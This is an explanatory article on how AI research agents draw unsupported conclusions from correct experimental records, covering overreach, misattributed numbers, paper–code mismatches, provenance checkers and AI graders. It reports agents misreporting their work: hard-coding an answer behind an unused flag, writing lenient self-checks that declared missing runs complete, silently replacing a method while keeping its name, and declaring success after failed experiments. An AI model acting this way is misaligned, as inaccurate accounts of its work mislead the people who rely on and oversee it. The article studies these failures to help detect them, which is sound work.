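# Unsupported conclusions from correct experimental records in research by AI agents

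## How a true record can carry a false conclusion

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results with little or no human help. Most consist of a large language model connected to a computer, where it writes code, runs programs, reads their output and chooses what to try next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, uses a slightly wider definition, which includes any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The most complete systems go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

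Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day the company's human staff work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. The agents also kept a ledger that linked each of 1.92 million figures in their studies to a file that a run had produced. Such a ledger can show where a number came from, but an agent can still make a false claim about that number even when every entry in the ledger is correct.

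### What an agent leaves behind

A run leaves artifacts, meaning anything that someone can inspect afterwards. They include the code, the configuration (a file of settings), the logs that programs write as they run, the result files with the scores, and often checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model). The write-up is a separate prose account, usually a paper or report, and many of its readers never open the artifacts.

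Experiment-tracking software is common and shows which run produced a given score. But Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, point out that a scientist checking an agent's work needs to see the link between a particular sentence and the evidence for it. They propose that agents record each claim as its own object, with pointers to the measurements it relies on and a separate entry for the outcome of any check.

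Outside readers often have less than that to work with. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% included the execution traces or seeds needed to repeat a run. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. Changing it changes the score even when the method stays the same.

### One log, four claims

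Take an invented case. An agent has the task of improving a method of reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for good answers. The agent adds a new term to the training procedure. It trains a model once with the term and once without it, and tests both on one dataset of 500 mathematics problems. The log shows 71.2% for the new method and 70.4% for the baseline, the existing method that serves as the point of comparison. The gap is four problems. The write-up then makes four claims:

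- The run scored 71.2.
- The method beats the baseline.
- The method improves reasoning in language models.
- It does so because it lowers gradient variance.

To check the score, a reader finds the result file, confirms that the entry belongs to this method, dataset and run, and compares the digits. This is a provenance check, which tests whether a reported number comes from the run that the text names. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic version, built because agents often attach a real number to the wrong experiment. The paper says explicitly that the recorded artifacts support a certified number, but that the experiment behind it may still be unsound. In the invented case, the log is enough to check the score but not any other item on the list.

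To show that a method beats the baseline, one has to know how much the score varies when only the seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe an example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were training language models to reason in Greek, and when the scores would not rise, they spent several weeks treating this as a fault in their training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point spread. By their account, all their claims had taken the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y", so B is worse, which assumed that a second run of A would score x again.

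Their setup may have been unusually variable, with one run in three collapsing. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test in which coding agents train language models, reports the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) across three training seeds. Most values are between one and three points, but they range from about 0.7 to 6.9. Even with the smallest spread, one run of each method would not be enough to tell whether a gap of 0.8 was real. The new method in the example may be better, but the log contains too few runs to establish that.

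Repeating the runs would not be enough either if the two methods had different budgets of compute, data and tuning effort. If the agent had tried ten learning rates for its own method and left the baseline on its default, the extra tuning alone might add four problems to its score. Scores also depend on test conditions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) took finished models and varied only how they ran the tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Moving one small model to a different computing cluster shifted its score by up to 8 points on AIME'24, a contest set with only 30 problems. When they re-tested several published reinforcement learning methods on a common setup, the improvements on one small model were within the range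 of chance variation in the original model's scores. Humans wrote those papers, so this mistake is not limited to agents.

The claim about reasoning in language models goes beyond the result in two ways. The first is that it treats a higher test score as a greater ability. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics. Researchers often test such models on other subjects and take a higher score there as a sign that the learning carries over. Lyu took four public pairs of models, each a model before and after training, and scored the same stored outputs twice on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 with a program that accepted a stated answer anywhere in the text, so the answers themselves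 had improved only a little. Over all the comparisons, 82% of the gain came from a change of format. Before training, the models tended to end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B"; afterwards they more often put the letter in a box, which is where most of the public programs looked first.

The other way a conclusion can go too far is in scope, meaning the range of models, datasets, scales and conditions it is supposed to cover. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that training with random rewards raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little under random rewards, or got worse. The cause is unsettled, but one possibility is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data.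 Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could complete under 4%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced the gain on Qwen models with a narrow set of training prompts, and found that random rewards made OLMo models worse. An agent that had tested only the Qwen model could have logged every number correctly and still concluded, wrongly, that random rewards teach models mathematics.

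A claim about language models in general would require testing the invented method on several model families and datasets, preferably including some datasets newer than the models. It would also require checking the outputs to see whether the four extra problems came from better reasoning or tidier formatting.

The log contains no measurement of gradient variance, so it doesn't support the explanation that lower variance raised the score. In reinforcement learning, the gradient is an estimate, made from a limited sample of attempts, of how to adjust the model. Its variance is how much that estimate scatters from one sample to the next. Less scatter generally makes learning steadier, so the explanation is plausible. Supporting it would require measuring the variance in both runs, then testing whether the lower variance caused the higher score. One such test would be to reduce the variance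 in a different way, with larger samples, and see whether the score rises similarly.

A very similar claim failed this kind of test. Several papers had introduced a correction to the gradient estimate that depended on the action chosen as well as the situation, and the standard explanation for their better results was that the correction greatly reduced variance. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance into three parts, only one of which the correction could affect. On common benchmark tasks, the learned correction did not significantly reduce variance compared with an older one that ignored the action. They then read the public code for three of the methods and found that the gains came from small implementation choices that departed from the published descriptions.

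### Six kinds of failure

The example can go wrong in at least six ways, all of which leave 71.2 and 70.4 untouched.

An agent can choose which runs to report. Suppose it had trained the new method nine times and the baseline once, and reported the best of the nine. The 71.2 would be a real score, but the highest of several varying scores tends to be above the typical one even when the method is no better than the baseline. The same problem arises when an agent tries six datasets and reports only the one where its method did better.

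A conclusion can be broader than the evidence supports, as when an agent measures a gain with one model on one dataset and concludes that it holds for language models in general. The conclusion can be false even if the measurement has no noise, because the gain could be perfectly repeatable on that model and absent everywhere else.

In an unequal comparison, or confounded comparison, the two sides differ in something besides the method, so the gap cannot be attributed to the method. One obvious cause is tuning one side more than the other. The cause in Lyu's result is less obvious, because the same program scored both models but happened to suit the usual behavior of only one.

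A method is misdescribed when the text doesn't match the code. For example, the write-up might describe a new term in detail while the configuration sets its weight to zero. Any difference between the two runs is then due to chance, because the agent has compared the baseline with itself. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several forms of this mismatch, including a module that runs but follows different steps from those in the text, one that is missing, and one that exists in the code but is never called.

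An unsupported explanation is one that nobody tested, or that the agent's own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, uses the title phrase for cases where the evidence an agent presents supports its result but not its explanation of that result. Eulig also applies the phrase to agents that claim a mechanism is general after trying one or two conditions, so in practice this failure and the narrow base often occur together.

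The last of the six is treating a weak search that found nothing as proof that nothing exists. An agent would do this if it tried its method on a small set of programming problems, saw no difference and wrote that the method has no effect on programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent drew a negative conclusion from six statistics that it had designed by hand, and a human expert's main criticism was that it had generalized from limited experiments.

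Failures of this sort are common. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight systems and had an AI judge inspect the logs, code, data and report of all 800 runs. The judge found a conclusion that the method did not support in 77.5% of runs, code that differed from the method in the report in 72.1%, and a report that claimed too much while burying negative results in 78.1%. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the experts had not found about 15% of the faults the judge flagged, and the judge missed about 19% of the faults the experts found. Errors of that size would change the percentages, but the failures would still be common.

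### Overreach, fabrication and deception

All six are forms of overreach, where the artifacts are genuine but the written claim goes further than they support. Fabrication, by contrast, means reporting a number that no run produced, such as a score of 70.4 for a baseline the agent never trained. A provenance check can raise suspicion of fabrication by showing that a number has no source in the files, but it cannot prove it, because the agent may have computed the value and failed to save it. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such numbers "not found" rather than fabricated.

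Among the eight systems that Fei and colleagues tested, the rate of invented results also varied much more than the rate of unsupported claims. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two best systems and in 36 of 100 for the worst, while unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight. Fei and colleagues attribute that similar rate to a missing step: nothing requires the agent to compare its report with the files that contradict it before it finishes, even though both are usually in the same folder. The two faults are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, if a methods section describes a procedure that the code never contained, the agent has invented work, even if every number reported with it is real.

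A false claim is deceptive only if the agent produced it in order to mislead, and a log rarely shows that. The commands, outputs and text in a log usually fit an oversight as well as a concealment. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. This is weaker evidence of intent than it might be for a human author, because the agent had written the flaw down where anyone could read it, and these systems have no mechanism that makes the report depend on the self-review.

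One of their cases is harder to interpret. An agent had to search for the arrangement of operations that would minimize errors in a quantum computing task. Its program wrote out a stored answer and ran the real search only if the user switched on a setting that the graders never used. This looks like a hidden cheat, but a comment in the code disclosed the setup and explained how to run the search.

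Honest error is common enough to be a plausible explanation in most cases. Kirouane and Petrocheilos misread noise as effects for weeks, then published an account of the mistake. In the first laboratory of the experiment Maier describes, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting a headline result. Shen and colleagues leave intent out of their classification and compare only the text with the code and the results, which a reviewer can do without guessing why the agent wrote what it did.

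## Tracing reported numbers to their runs, and what that leaves unchecked

An open research problem has no known answer to grade an agent against, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The resulting benchmark has 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, and must submit a new paper with its own code and logs. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

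The grader was also an AI agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It went through each submission four times, answering a list of specific questions. One group of questions concerned integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. A submission had to pass every question in this group. Only 21 of the 135 did, and no submission met all of the scientists' conditions. Of those 21, eleven came from an agent that also ran on GPT-6 Astra, six from one on OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and four from one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

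Among the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in the files, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Only 21 had a misleading comparison or conclusion. That count probably understates the problems with conclusions, because the benchmark grades scientific quality separately. In that grading, the grader found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 of the 135 submissions.

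### Real numbers in the wrong place

To check whether results like these are fabricated, as people often say, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the 540 judgments that the benchmark's creators had released, four for each submission. Combining the repeats gave 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity questions. Submissions failed 52% of the questions that compared the paper with the code and 38% of those that traced numbers, but only 1% of those about results typed directly into the code, which suggests that outright invention was rare. Because a failed question doesn't show what was wrong with a particular number, the team also took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each by hand.

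Of the 256 numbers in the sample, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files at all. The sample overrepresented numbers that an automatic checker had already accepted. After correcting for that, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source.

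Some of these mistakes would change a paper's conclusion. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value belonged to the baseline. Others reported a single seed's result as the average over three seeds, or a standard deviation as an error score. In one case, a reported overhead of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

The estimate rests on only 53 unsupported numbers, and both annotators belonged to the research team, though they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source", so the first pass may have been slightly too generous to the agents.

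The balance between misattribution and invention probably also depends on the agents. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 numerical results and figure labels from 144 AI-written papers by reading the code and running it where necessary. They report a fabrication rate of 21.2%, but they count any mismatch between the paper and the code or its results as fabrication, including many that could be honest mistakes. For example, of the 206 claims they class as "result fabrication", 86% conflicted with a log or file kept by the agent that wrote the paper. But in roughly 520 claims, simulated or hard-coded values had replaced part of the experiment, which is much closer to invention. The 144 papers included some from an older system, the AI Scientist of 2024.

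### How the checker works

Searching the agent's files for a reported number is the obvious automatic check, but it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled. A misattributed number is, by definition, somewhere in the files. Large result folders also contain so many values that a short number will often match one by accident. When the team altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

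Their own checker therefore uses the words around a number as well as its value. It first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters of text or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.

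It then indexes each value in the agent's result files and logs with its label, such as the chain of names that leads to the value in a structured file. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that an agent typed into its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

For each number in the paper, the checker finds all the entries that round to it and scores how well each entry's label matches the words around the number. The score is the number of shared words divided by the geometric mean of two counts: the words around the number, and the distinct words in the label and surrounding text combined. For example, if a sentence has nine relevant words and a label has four, three of which are also in the sentence, there are ten distinct words in total, so the score is 3 divided by the square root of 9 × 10, or about 0.32. The best-fitting entry must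 score at least 0.12.

The last step guards against coincidence. The checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values made by moving the number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit. For 0.8749, the nearest decoys are 0.8747 and 0.8751. If the search for a decoy finds an entry whose label fits just as well, the original match may have been luck. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than all ten decoys.

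In one submission, the agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found the value 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for part of its method. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, and the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators agreed with both verdicts.

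Adding the word score to the plain search raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise this share further in the labelled sample. They did cut the rate at which the checker certified deliberately false values from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they would matter more with an agent that invented its results.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right result, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval, 84 to 97%). The team had fixed the thresholds before labelling anything. On submissions set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

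This precision reduces coverage, and the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Annotators could trace most of the uncertified numbers they examined, including 19 of 31 in the final test and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. Treating an uncertified result as false would therefore usually be a mistake.

The scores of 71.2% and 70.4% from the invented mathematics example show how a correct number can fail the check. They are eight units apart in the last digit, so each is a decoy for the other. If a short sentence mentions both, only one can have the better-fitting label, so the checker will leave at least one correct score uncertified. Correct numbers can also go uncertified in long sentences with several results, because the extra words weaken the match.

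A language model misses fewer traceable numbers than the checker but accepts more unsupported ones. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Requiring both to accept a number worked best. In the data the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker to certify what it can, then a language model to sort the rest for human review.

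They also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. On average it certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to differences in traceability, because in the labelled sample the checker had found about half of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for the other agents combined. That comparison is weak because they had deliberately drawn about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which pushes the two rates closer together. Some of the gap may instead come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files.

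The benchmark's grader rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers Claude Opus 5.5 reported. The grader has only two or three number-tracing questions per submission, so it may have checked a few headline figures and found them correct while the rest were harder to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they would need more labelled numbers from that agent to test it.

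### A second judge

The figure of 21 passes in 135 also depends on the grader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the official instructions and questions. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official grader had passed 6. Opus passed 7 submissions that the official grader had failed, and failed 1 that the official grader had passed.

The two judges gave the same answer to 81% of the integrity questions, but a submission must pass every question, so one changed answer can reverse the overall result. Both judges found the fewest failures among OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to show that this was more than chance. The judges also ran in different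 software, and no human expert settled their disagreements, so it isn't clear which was more accurate. The ranking of the groups is therefore somewhat better supported than any particular pass rate.

### When every number passes

Even a perfect provenance check would leave the conclusion untested, because a certified number can still come from an unsound experiment. Suppose an agent writes:

"The new loss reached an accuracy of 0.847, against 0.812 for the baseline, which shows that it improves reasoning in language models."

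If both scores are in the result files under clear labels, the checker will certify them. But suppose the configuration files show that the agent trained the new method for three times as many steps as the baseline. The extra training could account for the whole gain, which would leave the conclusion without support. The checker would miss this because the conclusion itself contains no number to look up. If the agent had written that the new loss "does not improve reasoning", the two scores would still have passed. The checker also ignores word order, so it could certify the scores even if the agent had swapped them in the sentence.

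A provenance check also starts from the numbers in the paper, so it cannot detect a missing experiment. One agent in the benchmark, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs finished, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

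Other proposals for tracing claims to evidence have a similar gap. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate standard for each kind of claim. A number must trace to a recorded output, a description of a method must trace to the code, and a conclusion must follow from such claims by reasoning that a reader can verify. But its audit of 75 AI-written papers checked only scores, rule-breaking, references and whether the method matched the code, not whether the conclusions followed. The claim records that Yin and colleagues propose can include a verdict, but a person or system still has to reach it, and they note that recording a claim does not guarantee its truth. Reviewers can check more by reading the code and logs alongside the paper, as *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) did for 117 papers by coding agents.

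Correct numbers can also make the statements around them look more reliable than they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes a case in which Claude Fable 5, acting as a reviewer, presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. The human author spotted the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's description of the experimental design, then checked the source documents. The model then admitted the mistakes.

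In the experiment with 936 agents and their ledger of figures, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every one they tested. Yet Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and a small experiment will often produce one even when the effect is real.

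## Methods described as something other than what the code did

Sentences about method often contain no numbers, so a provenance check misses them. Yet mismatches between paper and code were the most common integrity failure in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The best-documented example is a paper that passed peer review in 2025. The developers of the AI system that wrote it also audited its code and published their findings.

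### The paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist-v2 is a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. It starts from a broad topic, proposes ideas, writes and runs code, and produces a finished manuscript. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three of the agent's manuscripts to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The team picked three ideas out of about forty, then the best of several manuscripts for each idea, but did not edit any code, results or text. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

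The paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to work out 3+4 and 7\*2 should also be able to work out 3\*7. The system trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network) to read an arithmetic expression one character at a time and output the answer. An LSTM keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, and updates it after every character.

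The proposed method was a regularization term, which is a penalty added to the training objective to influence how the network learns. The manuscript defined it as

L(comp) = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

where hₜ is the hidden state after character t, and T is the number of characters. Training then minimized the ordinary prediction error plus λ times this penalty, with λ setting its strength. A large jump in the hidden state from one character to the next makes the penalty larger. The manuscript's reasoning was that smaller jumps would encourage the network to build its answer by adding up parts.

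Without the penalty, the network reached about 84% accuracy on the test set. Raising λ made the penalty smaller but did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The manuscript concluded that this kind of regularization may not be enough to improve compositional generalization.

### What the code did

When Yamada and colleagues read the code, they found that the penalty applied to the output of the embedding layer, which comes before the LSTM, rather than to the LSTM's hidden state. The training loop stored this output in a variable called "hidden_states". The embedding layer works like a lookup table that gives each character its own list of numbers. The character 3 therefore has the same embedding in 3+4 as in 7\*3, whereas the LSTM's hidden state after reading a 3 depends on everything before it.

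Neighbouring characters in these expressions are always a digit and an operator, so the penalty in the code pushed the embeddings of digits and operators closer together. It put no direct limit on how the LSTM combined them. The network could have reduced the penalty by shrinking every embedding and letting the LSTM scale them back up. The manuscript treated a smaller penalty as a sign that the network was learning compositional representations, an inference Yamada and colleagues call a stretch. The negative result might be correct for embeddings, but the system never tested the method its paper described.

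The test data did not match their description either. According to the manuscript, the test set consisted of 200 expressions "not seen during training", but the code drew the training and test sets at random from the same pool. That pool held only 81 possible expressions for each operator, one for each ordered pair of digits from 1 to 9. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with two operators and report that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

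The true overlap was probably much higher than 57%. Two operators allow 162 expressions, and the training set had 1,000 random draws. The chance that a given expression never came up is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so almost every test expression should also have been in the training set. The 57% may come from counting repeated expressions only once, since 200 draws from 162 expressions contain about 115 different ones, and 115 is 57% of 200. Even with four operators, about 95% of the test expressions would have appeared in training. The 84% accuracy therefore mostly reflects expressions that the network had already seen, and is weak evidence of how well it handles new combinations, with or without the penalty.

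In another experiment, the paper's text contradicted its chart. The system had added attention, which lets a network draw on every character directly instead of relying on the final summary. The manuscript reported that this version was about as accurate as the plain LSTM and suggested that "deeper architectural limitations" might explain the difficulty. But the chart showed 100% accuracy with attention, far above the plain LSTM. The caption repeated the error, even though the system used a model that can read images to check captions against figures.

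The manuscript's settings also differed from the code's in smaller ways. The manuscript listed a dropout rate of 0.2 (the share of the network randomly switched off during training), but the code used 0.3. It also named an activation function that the code did not use.

### What the reviewers noticed

Yamada and colleagues published two of the three reviews, with the reviewers' permission, and summarized all three. One reviewer gave the paper a 7, was fairly confident, and described the method as penalizing changes in the hidden state, just as the manuscript did. The other published reviewer gave it a 6 and reported low confidence. All the reviewers wanted a clearer explanation of why smaller changes between hidden states should help. They also objected that experiments on one type of network could not support conclusions about neural networks in general, which was a fair criticism. Neither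 the published reviews nor the summary mentions the embeddings, the overlap or the attention result.

A reviewer who saw only the manuscript, not the code or logs, could hardly have caught the embedding error, because the formula and the text both referred to hidden states. The other two problems were easier to spot. The attention chart was in the appendix. The manuscript also gave "3+4" and "7\*2" as examples alongside a training set of 1,000 expressions, so a reader who counted the possible expressions would have had good reason to doubt that 200 unseen ones were left.

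A human check of the code also missed the embedding error. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a later account by much of the same team, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that they selected manuscripts for submission partly by whether the code correctly implemented the proposed idea. The idea may have been too vague for this check to help. It called for a penalty on the network's "internal representations" without specifying a layer, and embeddings arguably fit that description. The claim about hidden states came later, in the manuscript, so comparing the code with the idea would not have exposed the error.

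Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation of the main idea and errors in experimental code among their system's common failures. Either can lead to a false finding if the write-up describes the plan instead of what the code did. In the workshop paper, the system suggested that its negative result might be due to a conflict between the penalty and the main training objective, but it had not run the method it described.

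### When an agent replaces the method

The embedding error may have been an oversight, caused partly by a misleading variable name. In other cases, the agent replaced the method and recorded the change in its log. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, call this implementation drift. When the planned method proves difficult, the agent switches to something simpler and more familiar instead of fixing the underlying problem. They attempted four research projects with agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran most of the experiments. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper, written by Claude Code, that appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

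One of the failed projects was about planning when actions have uncertain results, such as walking on slippery ice. It was meant to jointly train a simulator of the environment and a differentiable tree search, a planner that looks ahead along branching sequences of actions. But Claude Code wrote a planner that could process only one situation at a time, while the training loop sent it many at once. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, and the runs kept hitting time limits.

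Claude Code then rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, a standard approach where one network chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. In its log, it described the new version as much more efficient and claimed that this version preserved the project's core idea of joint optimization. The method no longer used tree search but was still called "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search.

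In this case, a separate agent evaluating the output caught the change. It called the name a misnomer and recommended openly documenting how the method had changed. It also pointed out that the experiment had not really tested the hypothesis. Both the new method and the baseline avoided almost every accident in the simple test game, so neither had room to outperform the other.

In another project, the code included the new method, but it had no effect. The agents were training a simulator to match a vision model's representation of each frame instead of the frame's pixels. The code calculated this new loss, but a "detach" command stopped its gradient from reaching the part of the simulator that produces the images, so that part could not learn from it. The code also used placeholder rewards of zero instead of the real ones, and the baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks.

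The remaining failed project was a study of cooperation in the card game Hanabi. The agent wrote in the code that it had produced only a skeleton or short prototype of the plan, but a methods section based on the plan would leave this out.

Trehan and Chopra also found that agents declared success after experiments had failed. The agents picked out positive signs and ignored basic faults, and their drafts called the work "the first ever paper" in an area or claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. This happened partly because the agents judged experiments from summary reports written during the run instead of from the raw logs. If a summary was too optimistic, the next agent treated it as evidence. Even in the project that led to a published paper, people had to point out faulty outputs and tone down the draft. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this optimism comes from training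 models to please human raters, but did not test that.

Four projects are too few to show how often implementation drift happens, and their models date from 2025. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists "instruction drift" among the main causes of failure in newer agents, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports mismatches between plan and execution in 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent.

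### An earlier example

Sakana's first AI Scientist, announced in 2024, made similar but cruder mistakes. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked it to find ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest things such as films to users. One of the ideas they supplied involved cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. The usual k-fold version splits the data into k parts, or folds, and trains k times, each time holding out a different part for testing. The e-fold version saves energy by choosing the number of folds, e, as it goes.

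The system planned to try values of e from 2 to 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline. The results made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because e-fold is designed only to save computation. The experiment did not support the conclusion that e-fold was better, and the system did not detect any problem.

That version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could only modify a program that the user supplied. The AI Scientist-v2 writes its own code, repeats its best experiments with different seeds and checks its figures with an image-reading model. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 also critiques the code during the experiments. This critique could catch an e that never changes, but it cannot catch a false description that the system adds later, when it writes the paper.

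### Why a rerun leaves the error in place

Rerunning an experiment's code will reproduce its scores even if the methods section describes the code incorrectly. If the code penalizes embeddings, the rerun will penalize them too. If it draws the test set from the same pool as the training set, the new test set will overlap with the training set in the same way.

When Yamada and colleagues reran the attention experiment with the original digits, they again got 100% accuracy with attention and 85% for the plain LSTM. The rerun confirmed the chart but could not correct the claim that the two were similar. They learned more by replacing the single digits with numbers from 10 to 19. Accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to zero for the plain LSTM, so the perfect score had depended on an easy task.

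Meng and colleagues therefore check scores and method descriptions separately in their audit. One check reruns the submitted code and compares the score with the one in the paper. In another, a language model reads the methods section beside the code several times and decides by majority vote whether they match. The share of papers that passed this check ranged from 20% to 80% across the four existing systems they audited. For their own system, 14 of 15 papers passed.

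That check counts a paper as misaligned only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. It would probably flag a "tree search" that contained no tree search. The workshop paper is a harder case, because the code applied broadly the same formula as the text, but to a different layer. To find that error, a reviewer has to trace each symbol in the formula back to the line that computes it. For hₜ this takes one step, since the line that fills "hidden_states" calls the embedding layer, but a reviewer who trusted the variable's name would miss the error.

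To check a claim that test expressions were "not seen during training", a reviewer can look for expressions that appear in both the training and test sets. For a new loss, the reviewer can measure whether its gradient reaches the part of the network that the paper says it trains. The reviewer can also compare reported settings, such as the dropout rate, with the configuration.

All of this requires artifact-aware review, where the reviewer reads the code, logs and result files alongside the paper. A language model can do some of this review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives an AI auditor the task description, paper, code and logs. The auditor is told to check for data leakage, such as test examples getting into the training data, and to support its findings with direct evidence from those files.

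A mismatch between a paper and its code can be fixed by changing either one. In the workshop paper, replacing "hidden states" with "embeddings" would make the description of the penalty accurate, but the argument for the method was about hidden states and would no longer apply to the experiment. Testing the original idea would require new code, new runs and a test set that the network had not already seen.

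## Choosing benchmarks and results after the fact: controlled tests of two AI scientist systems

A paper can describe its code accurately and still mislead, because the agent also chooses which datasets to test on and which results to report.

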